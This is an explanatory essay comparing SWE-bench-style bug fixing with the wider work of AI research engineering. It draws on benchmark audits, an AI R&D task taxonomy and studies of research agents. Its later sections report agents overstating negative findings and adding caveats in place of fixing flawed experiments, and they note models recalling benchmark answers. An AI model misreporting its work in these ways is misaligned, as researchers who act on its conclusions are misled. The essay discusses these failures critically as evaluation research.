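# What machine-learning research engineering demands that fixing GitHub issues does not

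## What a GitHub issue-resolution task asks for

Machine-learning research engineering is the work of building, running and analysing machine-learning experiments. A research engineer writes the code that trains a model, chooses which variants to try, monitors the training and decides whether the result means anything. AI companies now give parts of this work to AI systems. How much of it these systems could take over matters well beyond those companies, because a system that could do all of it could speed up the development of its own successors.

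Much of the public evidence on that question comes from a related activity, fixing faults in existing software. In an issue-resolution task, an AI system receives a code repository (all the files of a software project) and a written issue (a user's report of a fault, or sometimes a request for a feature). The system returns a change to the code and passes if the changed code satisfies a set of hidden tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known collection of such tasks, draws them from the public records of GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. A high score is good evidence of skill at this kind of programming, but whether it is also evidence about research engineering depends on what the tasks contain.

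### How an item comes about

On GitHub, a programmer who wants to change a project submits a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge the change if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues began with 93,139 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects, among them the web framework Django and the plotting library Matplotlib. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved a linked issue and edited the project's test files, which suggests that the programmer had written a test for the fix. That left 11,407 candidates.

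For each candidate, they restored the repository to its base commit, the version the programmer started from. They split the programmer's work into the new tests and everything else, which they called the gold patch. They then ran the tests without the gold patch and again with it. A fail-to-pass test fails the first time and passes the second, so it detects the fault. A pass-to-pass test passes both times and checks that existing behavior still works. The team discarded candidates that had no fail-to-pass test or failed to install or run. They also aimed to discard candidates whose tests call a function introduced by the gold patch, because a solver could not guess the function's name. About one pull request in forty remained, 2,294 in all.

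Scoring repeats the procedure with the solver's patch in place of the gold one. An item counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and the benchmark score is the percentage of items resolved. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the repository has 438,000 lines of code and the gold patch is 33 lines, so a good part of the difficulty is finding the code to change. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the items.

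### One item, from Django

Grosse reported a small fault in Django in the ticket *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django checks new usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which should admit only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of the text, so Django accepted usernames that ended in a newline. Grosse explained this in the ticket and suggested ending the pattern with `\Z` instead, which matches only at the very end. The ticket is labelled "Easy pickings".

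The issue and its fix became item django\_\_django-11099. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the accepted change, which replaces `$` with `\Z` on two lines of one file. A test for the fault only needs to submit a name ending in a newline and confirm that Django rejects it.

The tests can be just as short. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an item from SymPy, a symbolic algebra library, as an example of a good item. The issue shows that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the fail-to-pass test checks in a single line that the same call now returns the right expression. Tests also catch fixes that apply too broadly. Jimenez and colleagues describe an item from Sphinx, a documentation generator, where a model edited the correct function but made it behave as if an optional setting were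 always on, so a test that ran with the setting off failed.

The Django fix is slightly smaller than most. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, analysed the 500 items of the subset that most developers report. Bug fixes make up 87% of these items. Annotators estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the items and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. The accepted changes average 5 lines in the quicker group and 14 in the slower. The time estimates are probably too low, since engineers who fixed four items from the under-15-minute group took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four items are too few to be sure, but even the slowest fix took less than a morning.

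### What the solver receives

The solver today is usually an agent, a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line. The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. It can be as simple as the loop SWE-bench's website uses to compare models on equal terms, in which the model issues a command, receives the output and issues the next command. More elaborate scaffolds can change the result a great deal. OpenAI noted that on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-item subset, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one, so every score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

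Before the agent starts, someone has already noticed a problem and described it. In the Django case, the reporter had also found the cause and proposed a fix, which Brand and Denain consider a normal feature of good bug reports rather than a flaw in the benchmark.

The agent also starts in a working environment. Each task runs in a container, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The container is an isolated Linux installation with the project's dependencies already in place. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the repository's later history, where the agent could otherwise read the human solution.

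An agent can check a fix quickly, and repeated checks almost always give the same result. It cannot see the grading tests, but it can write a script that triggers the fault and run it as often as it likes. *XAgent* (Huynh, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine as reproducing the fault, locating the responsible code, writing a patch and validating it. When results do vary, the cause is mostly installation problems; Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 items because they do not run reliably on its machines. An agent that sees the crash disappear knows within moments that it has fixed the fault it reproduced, but its check can still be too narrow. In an item from the plotting library Seaborn, one kind of plot crashed, and several leading agents repaired only that kind, while the grading tests also covered a related one.

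The agent only has to deliver a patch. It doesn't have to explain why the repair was worth making or what the project should do next. The cost is also low. Huynh and colleagues report about $1.56 per issue for their agent on SWE-bench Lite. The format is regular enough that agents can now produce the test items too. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) had agents assemble 198 items for four software-engineering tasks, including bug repair, at an average of $0.79 and 36 minutes each, and 180 of them met all of the criteria.

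### The screening behind SWE-bench Verified

Many of the original items were unfair. One, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, concerned a setting that the code ignored. The repaired code passed the hidden test only if it issued a deprecation warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion that the solver never sees.

To remove such cases, OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team and hired 93 Python developers to examine 1,699 of the items. Three developers rated each item from 0 to 3 on whether the issue left out too much and on whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings, so a single rating of 2 or 3, which meant a severe defect, was enough to exclude an item. The developers flagged 38.3% of the items for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many items had both defects, and OpenAI dropped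 68.3% of the candidates for these and a few other problems. It built the 500-item SWE-bench Verified from the rest, taking as many of the longer tasks as it could and choosing the others at random. OpenAI conceded that the filter was probably too strict. Its model GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original.

The screening made sense for a test of repair skill, because we learn nothing about a solver's ability when it fails an impossible item. But it also deliberately removed ambiguity. Brand and Denain point out that this leaves a biased sample of real programming, in which the issue is clear and the solution well defined. The screening excluded the work an engineer does to find out what a request means, or whether it makes sense at all.

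### Scores, audit and withdrawal

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and progress had slowed. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified*, a page that collects published results, listed a top score of about 90%.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the remaining problems, those that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material defects in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. For instance, the tests for a problem from the code checker Pylint require a function name that the issue never mentions, a defect that the original filter should have caught. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 defective problems, or 16%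 of the full set, well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier.

The audit also found that models had seen the answers. SWE-bench takes its problems from public repositories, and developers train their models on the same repositories. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the issue and the two-line patch for the Django item described above when given little more than the item's identifier. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. If the tests for about 16% of the items reject correct work, scores near 90% are hard to explain without some recall or lucky guesses. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, but its *Separating signal from noise* reports that scores on the successor's public tasks rose from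 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

A patch that passes the tests may also not be good enough to merge. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of projects in the benchmark to review 296 patches by AI agents, along with human patches that their projects had already merged, without telling them which were which. Maintainers disagree among themselves, and these four accepted only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for this, METR found that they would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, some for poor style and others because the patch did not fix the fault or broke something else. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better, since each had a single attempt and no feedback. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025.

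These findings make small differences between scores meaningless, but they do not overturn the broader result that agents can usually repair small, well-described faults in Python projects for very little money.

### The vocabulary of a training run

Research engineering centers on training a model rather than writing a patch. A machine-learning model is essentially a large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is one execution of the process that fits those parameters to data. The program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how wrong its predictions are, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this for thousands of steps or more.

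The loss is the number that training is meant to lower. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its loss is usually the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 1/20, its loss would be ln 20, or about 3.0. If it gave each one a probability of 1/10, its loss would be about 2.3.

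Most training programs set the initial parameter values and shuffle the data at random. A number called the seed determines these random choices, and the same code with a different seed ends at a slightly different loss. Because runs can last for days or weeks, engineers save checkpoints, copies of a run's state from which it can restart after a crash. Most of the arithmetic in training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), so engineers measure computing use in GPU-hours. One GPU running for one hour uses one GPU-hour, and eight running for a day use 192 GPU-hours.

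An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system to see what it contributed. Huynh and colleagues ablated their bug-fixing agent and found that its two new components together improved performance by up to a relative 9%. To ablate a training method, an engineer may have to train a new model for every variant. A study of four components needs five variants, the complete method and four versions that each lack one component. With three seeds per variant, that is fifteen training runs, which take 2,880 GPU-hours if each run takes 192.

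## The work of AI research, and how much of it a bug fix exercises

The code for those fifteen runs is only one part of the study. Someone first has to decide that the four components are worth testing. Once the runs start, someone has to watch them and deal with crashes, then work out whether the differences in loss are meaningful and tell colleagues what to do as a result. An issue-resolution task resembles the coding, and a list of what AI researchers do makes it easier to judge how much of the other work it exercises.

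### A task list for AI research

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. For the United States, they rely on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations. Its closest match for an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of the 15 tasks listed there is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost anything a programmer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposes a much more detailed list of tasks for AI research alone. It appeared in a newsletter for more opinionated work, and Epoch AI notes that it gives only the views of its writers, Denain, Kwon and Ho.

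Forecasts of AI progress rely on whatever is easy to measure. Some forecasters extend a curve of computing power to the level they guess an automated researcher would need. Others extend METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI objects that the tasks behind the time horizon miss many of the complications of research. Fine-tuning a small model such as GPT-2 (training it a little further on new data) is a contained job. It is much harder to design a test of coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code and with no clear definition of success. The objection applies more strongly to SWE-bench Verified, because an agent there works on one small problem at a time and success is defined by the tests.

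The three made the list by reviewing earlier literature, brainstorming, and sorting over sixty tasks into six phases: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each phase has inputs and outputs. Run, for example, could start with a finished benchmark, including its scaffolds and infrastructure, and end with a set of final results. Run covers monitoring training runs and evaluations, fixing them when something goes wrong, keeping large clusters of machines working and in use, and keeping the systems that serve models to the public stable.

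The writers split a task when they thought AI could take over its parts at very different times. They split tasks that call for taste especially finely, since people disagree about those. An example is deciding whether to scale up a new recipe for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. They also considered arranging the list by stage of model development, but a task like writing experiment code would then have appeared under several stages.

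### How much of each task AI does

Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it occasionally helps with looking something up or polishing a draft. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task, but a person directs most of the work and reviews everything. At 3 ("collaborates"), AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the results. At 4 ("leads"), AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At 5, AI works autonomously, with little or no human involvement.

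An agent that turns a GitHub issue into a patch for a maintainer to review is working at about level 4. Level 5 would be too high, at least for the models of late 2025, because maintainers would have rejected many of their patches that passed the tests. Either rating would cover only one kind of task on a list of more than sixty.

The ratings are the writers' own estimates, which Epoch AI calls "quite subjective". Better ratings would require measurement, for instance with benchmarks that companies run internally. Even good ratings would not provide a forecast, because nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before research speeds up sharply. Some tasks may become unnecessary. For example, people write memos to summarise findings for one another, but AI systems might share results in some other way. Future systems might also make progress in ways very different from human research, and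 a list of human tasks would then miss what mattered.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since applied the scale to itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company examined internal records such as Slack messages and found that Claude worked at level 4 in 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that companies have no standard way to make this measurement and that using AI to judge AI-produced work carries its own risk. The 26% figure also doesn't show which kinds of work Claude leads. If most of the hours go to engineering, Claude could lead a quarter of the work while leading almost none of the deciding and interpreting.

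### The six phases beside an issue-resolution task

Owen (2024), also at Epoch AI, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, two years before the taxonomy appeared. Each spoke about their work for an hour. Four had experience developing large language models, at leading companies or in open-source projects, and the others worked on subjects such as model architectures and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

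Their account fits the later taxonomy well, except that Owen counts coding as part of designing an experiment, while the taxonomy makes it a separate phase, Build. The interviewees also made clear that the phases do not happen in order. A researcher coding a new architecture may hit a bug or a strange result, guess at the cause and run a smaller experiment to check the guess before returning to the original question.

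The table compares example tasks from both sources with what an agent does to resolve a GitHub issue. The phases given for the interviewees' tasks are approximate.

| Phase | Typical tasks | Does an issue-resolution task exercise it? | What the task leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing a research direction; judging whether a training recipe deserves a larger run | No. The issue already states the problem | Finding a question and judging whether the answer would be worth the cost |
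| Design | Turning an idea into an experiment plan; choosing what to test next | Barely. The agent may devise a script that triggers the fault | Choosing comparisons, and working out beforehand what each outcome would mean |
| Build | Writing experiment code; changing an architecture; creating a data set; making code faster; debugging | In part. The agent reads existing code, locates a fault, and writes and tests a repair | Prototypes, data sets, training environments, inference systems, performance work and private code |
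| Run | Allocating computing power; monitoring training; recovering from hardware faults; serving models | Barely. The agent runs short tests in a prepared container | Long runs, clusters of machines and live services |
| Analyze | Deciding whether results support a hypothesis; explaining a model's behaviour | In part. The agent reads error messages and traces them to a cause | Results that vary between runs or have several plausible explanations |
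| Communicate | Discussing work with colleagues; writing memos, papers and documentation | No. Only the patch counts toward the score | Explaining a result, and how far to trust it, to people who will act on it |

The time people spend on each phase is a poor guide to its importance. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are vital to a project, although these seem to take little time. One explained that if you pick an unimportant topic at the start, the rest of the project will be unimportant too. Issue-resolution tasks leave this work out, even though it could determine whether the rest of a researcher's week is useful.

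Larger experiments also take more work to run. Interviewees who worked on small experiments barely mentioned Run as separate work. Those who trained large models found it a serious challenge, and one described painstakingly keeping a spreadsheet of training jobs and consulting the documentation of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. A benchmark that omits this work leaves out a good deal of what an engineer does at a large AI company, but little of what a graduate student does.

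Other benchmarks test more of Run. CORE-Bench gives a model a published paper's data and code, and the model has to rerun the analysis and reproduce the reported results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the benchmark's ceiling fifteen months later. But the researchers behind each reproduced paper had already chosen the question, designed the experiments and written the code. Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and argues that only direct evidence from inside the companies can.

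### The parts of Build that a repair leaves out

Resolving a GitHub issue mostly exercises Build, and only part of that phase. Owen distinguishes three kinds of engineering work: prototype engineering, which produces the first working version of an experiment; performance engineering, which improves some measurable property of an existing system; and debugging. A GitHub issue mostly calls for debugging, and the fix is usually a short change to a project whose structure other people have already settled. A prototype can begin with no existing code. One interviewee described noticing something odd in a large model and then building the simplest possible example from scratch to understand it.

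Work on data sets is another omission. An engineer may try to improve a model by changing its training data rather than the training program. One of Owen's interviewees described adjusting the data mixture (the proportions in which training draws on different sources) and then evaluating the effect. A test can confirm within seconds that a data file loads correctly, but finding out whether a new mixture is better requires training a model on it. The same interviewee pointed out that none of the evaluation tasks under discussion covered creating or selecting data, although both take considerable research effort.

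Engineers also build environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. An environment supplies the tasks, the tools and the program that awards the reward. Building one is in effect writing the hidden tests rather than trying to pass them, so the engineer has to anticipate correct answers that the tests might reject and wrong ones they might accept. Unfair tests remained in SWE-bench Verified even after screening, which shows how hard this is. Agents can do some of this work, as Bouzenia and Pradel found, but resolving issues doesn't exercise it.

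Inference systems, which run a trained model to produce answers, have to stay fast and recover from failures while people are using them. SWE-bench's tasks come from Python packages that programmers install, so an agent can repair one without operating a live service.

Performance work often starts with code that gives the right answer but takes too long or uses too much memory, and the engineer has to find out why. SWE-bench scores a patch by whether the tests pass, so a correct patch normally gains nothing by running faster. In research, the speed of the code may determine whether an experiment is affordable. The knowledge needed to improve performance can also be hard to find in writing. One of Owen's interviewees described reverse-engineering the design of AI chips to write faster code in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. Another said that much of the job was dealing with problems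 in large computing clusters, which a typical research paper would never mention. Both thought that models would struggle with this work because so little of it appears in their training data.

The code bases also differ, though more in familiarity than in size, because SWE-bench repositories are already large. Django and Matplotlib have been public for years, along with many discussions of how to use them, and some models can reproduce SWE-bench fixes from memory. A company's private training code has no such public record, so an agent has to learn unfamiliar conventions from the code itself and whatever documentation exists. One interviewee noted that a "well-defined" task could mean that the model had seen similar examples in training, or that it received the same documentation a human researcher would. An agent that succeeds only when it has seen similar examples would be less useful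 for new research, where such examples are rare.

### What carries over to research

Bug fixing is still relevant despite these gaps. All eight of Owen's interviewees called engineering and debugging important and time-consuming. One estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails to work, and expected a fairly complex method to need five rounds of it. Research engineers spend many hours reading other people's code, finding the part responsible for some behaviour, changing it and checking that nothing else broke, and an agent needs the same skills to fix a bug in Django.

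Owen tested this view by showing the interviewees two evaluation tasks then in development. In one, an agent was given an existing code base and trained models, and had to replace the attention mechanism with a sparse version, train the models further and evaluate them. (Attention relates each token in a language model to the others; sparse attention relates it to only some of them, which saves computing.) Five of the eight thought that an agent able to implement and run well-defined experiments of this kind would significantly accelerate AI research. One, who had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, said that such an agent would automate 60% of the job.

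The other task was to fix a concurrency error in CUDA code. GPUs can process several queues of operations at once, and a concurrency error can arise when an operation in one queue reads data before an operation in another has finished writing it. Six of the eight expected an agent with this debugging skill to speed up research meaningfully. Three thought that help with even relatively easy bugs could be significant. Both tasks are much like a GitHub issue, since the agent receives existing code and a stated goal.

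The dissenters thought the hard part was elsewhere. One said that automating a well-defined experiment would save "hours or days in a multi-month project", and considered help with a crash far less valuable than help with code that runs without error but gives mathematically wrong results. This researcher also argued that writing the code yourself is part of doing new research, because it shows you every decision the experiment depends on, and you need to remember those decisions when something later goes wrong.

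Reliability matters more in research as well. When an agent fails to fix a bug, the tests fail and the project is no worse off. But suppose an agent implements and tests a new architecture from a paper, then reports that it failed. As another interviewee asked, does the architecture not work, or did the agent make a mistake? A team that draws the wrong conclusion may abandon a good idea, and checking the agent's code could take as much time as the agent saved.

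Automating research engineering therefore all but requires skill at resolving issues. An agent that could not navigate an unfamiliar repository would be of little use in a training code base, so the very low scores of 2023 were good evidence that automation was some way off. Today's high scores show that agents no longer face that obstacle, but not whether they can do the rest of the work.

Some of the interviewees' forecasts have proved more accurate than others. All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Only two expected agents to write and run experiments from a plain-language description within that time, and one of the pessimists called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. That bound now looks far too low, judging by researchers' own reports. METR's *Independent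 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on informal polls and interviews with the company's staff. According to The Indian Express' account of it, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People still controlled the research, and much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as an assistant. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily tell which kinds of work account for the gain.

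The estimate for the models themselves is much smaller. Their benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The two figures measure different things, and the gap has several possible explanations. People may overrate their own gains, and the newest models were available for only part of that year. Working twelve times faster on one's own tasks also may not make the research as a whole advance twelve times faster. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. But one of Owen's interviewees cautioned in 2024 that the effect on research could be much larger or smaller than the hours saved would suggest, because it depends on which tasks AI takes over.

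## Working toward a goal that no test defines

Research engineers often start with a much vaguer goal than an agent fixing the Django issue does. Someone asks them to make a model "more reliable", or wonders whether a method that worked on one model would help another, and they have to turn the request into a question that an experiment can answer.

To work toward a goal that no test defines, an engineer narrows the goal to a question, chooses a measure that stands for the goal, decides what evidence would settle the question, and judges when the evidence is good enough to stop. Engineers usually go through these steps more than once. If a measure turns out to be too slow or too crude, they have to rethink the question as well as the measure.

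Mistakes in this work often produce no error message. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a small example in which an agent running GPT-4o had to find the tallest building in the world in 1972 but searched only among buildings completed that year. The newer o1-preview looked for the tallest building standing in 1972, as most people would. A vague research goal leaves far more room for such misreadings, and it may have no obvious interpretation.

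### One aim, two projects

Suppose a company sells a model that takes a table of hospital patients, one per row, and predicts whether each patient will need to return within a month. A manager asks an engineer to "make the model more reliable on tables". The engineer finds that most complaints come from hospitals whose patients differ from those in the company's own data, a situation researchers call distribution shift. The model predicts correctly for 90% of patients at the hospital that supplied the company's data, but for only 75% at a new one.

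The engineer could reasonably measure accuracy at new hospitals, then gather data from more hospitals, retrain the model and check whether accuracy rises above 75%. The engineer could also reasonably measure how well the company can tell when accuracy has dropped, and build an alarm that examines each batch of new patients and warns staff when they should stop trusting the predictions. The alarm could succeed even if accuracy stayed at 75%. The two projects would share little code, but after either one the engineer could truthfully report that the model was more reliable. The better choice depends on the hospitals, because an alarm does little for a hospital with nobody free to check the predictions by hand.

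If the engineer chooses the alarm, they still have to decide what should set it off. A new hospital may record the same facts in different units or codes, which changes the data without making the predictions worse. If the alarm goes off at every change, staff will soon ignore it. The engineer would rather it went off only when accuracy falls, but nobody knows the true outcomes until weeks later, so the alarm has to detect the drop from the new rows and the model's behaviour.

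To show that the alarm works, the engineer needs batches where accuracy fell and batches where the data changed harmlessly. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that the alarm gives a randomly chosen harmful batch a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect alarm gives 1. Real examples are scarce, so an engineer may create artificial ones by altering existing data. The engineer then has to decide whether a good AUROC on artificial shifts is enough to call the alarm finished, whereas a fix for a GitHub issue is finished when it passes the hidden tests.

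### Giving agents an unpublished question

Agents are hard to test on this kind of work because nobody has an answer key. Benchmarks with automatic scoring mostly leave it out. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but peer review is unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

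In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed an alternative they call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the authors' answer or remember it from training, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

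The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One addresses almost exactly the alarm problem above, for TabPFN and similar models. These models take labelled rows together with new rows and predict the missing labels in one pass, without further training. The agent had to design a detector that exploits something particular to these models, warns when accuracy on new data is materially worse, and ignores harmless changes. The other paper concerns the "personas" of language models, their stable patterns of behaviour. The agent had to find out whether it could break a persona into separate traits and control them by adjusting the model's parameters. The authors wrote both questions without hinting at promising approaches.

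Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to spend on its own model use. It also had a Linux machine, web access and GPU credits. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. They could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a reviewing subagent (a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and the NeurIPS review form). Apart from granting the extension, the team intervened only to repair a fault in the scaffold and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

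Before the runs, the team asked twelve of its members what they expected. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about failures expected an agent to get stuck in errors it could not resolve. That was too pessimistic, since the agents searched the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers without help with the research engineering. The members also gave a median chance of 30% that the authors would rate a paper a weak accept or better, and the authors rejected both papers.

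| Criterion | Persona paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

### What went wrong with the papers

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, such as how strongly it attended to each labelled row. None of them beat simpler methods, and the agent concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed the paper, accepted the results because he had found in his own work that the signals the agent tried don't help. But he called the general conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failures don't prove that every internal signal would fail.

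The agent also proposed a detector that used only the model's predictions. It beat two established detectors, but the agent had rewritten one of them instead of using the public code. Nguyen thought the method essentially repeated published work. The new detector's AUROC was 0.76 on artificial shifts but 0.60 on real ones, not far above guessing. AUROC was a sensible score to choose, but the agent calculated it on data that could not show whether the detector worked.

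The persona paper relied on a doubtful measure. The agent trained models toward five traits, including "formal" and "cheerful", and judged the result mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, pointed out that this could be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words whether or not anything else about it has changed. He also found the choice of traits arbitrary. But he thought it was significant that the paper found a model could take on the style of a misaligned model without giving seriously harmful answers or taking harmful actions.

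The logs show that both agents began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' early ideas. The persona agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but committed to the first after 5 hours because it gave some positive results. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It relied on small tests, which can fail either because the idea is wrong or because the test is too weak to show an effect. The agents tended to assume that the idea was wrong. They also started with their most ambitious ideas, so each hasty rejection left them with something less interesting. Neither started over later, though both had more than half of their API budget left at the end.

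Feedback did not fix the projects' problems. The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the authors, including that the persona traits were hand-picked. But it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. They usually narrowed a claim or added a caveat when they needed to redesign the experiment. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

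Kirgis and colleagues warn against concluding that AI models can already judge research and only need to act on their judgments. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) has a similar problem. Its agents chose their own questions over five runs, and two AI models each reviewed every resulting paper twice. Nobody had calibrated those twenty reviews against human decisions, so they are weak evidence that the agents chose good questions.

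Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether the failures were specific to one model or scaffold. The new agent clearly improved by finding and using a data set with a real shift, but its experiments were still too small to support its conclusions. Its paper again reported a negative result with no novel contribution.

### How much two rejections can show

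Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa wrote in his notes that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a remark he said he would leave out of a real review. He might have reacted the same way to an agent that found a good but different answer.

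The people who ran the study also had expectations. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over whether AI could rapidly improve itself. They recruited collaborators with other views, some of whom thought the logs showed agents sticking to an early belief, while the main team saw a lack of creativity.

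The conditions may also have hurt the agents. They had to produce a paper and could not report that they had no answer, which may have encouraged the sweeping negative claim about TabPFN. The original authors had months to work and far more GPU time. The scaffold fault forced resets that erased some of the TabPFN agent's working context 14 times and the persona agent's 5 times, though their papers had similar weaknesses. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

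Still, any careful reader can see the central defects without sharing the reviewers' taste. A few failed signals do not rule out all signals, and a word count is a poor test of personality. We can learn little from the scores about how often agents fail, but the logs show how they can fail when they have to set their own standard.

### The same model with a score to raise

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in a study at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to build agents they call automated alignment researchers. Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend. The agents had to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and hallucination (making claims that a given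 source does not support).

For each behaviour, the researchers supplied three to five benchmarks and a score. The score for one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed gap = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model starts at 40% and training brings it to 70%, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* results and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only about 32%, so an agent gains little by improving some benchmarks and neglecting another. The researchers also disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's performance on mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

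Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score from a separate program. It then posted the result for the other agents to read and repeated the process, for up to 48 hours in total.

The agents found methods that improved all ten behaviours. Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For every behaviour, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the gains persisted in longer simulated conversations, and the methods still worked on larger models.

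For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, while six human researchers averaged 20%. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people could choose or build the benchmarks, agents could search for promising methods, and people could then refine those methods.

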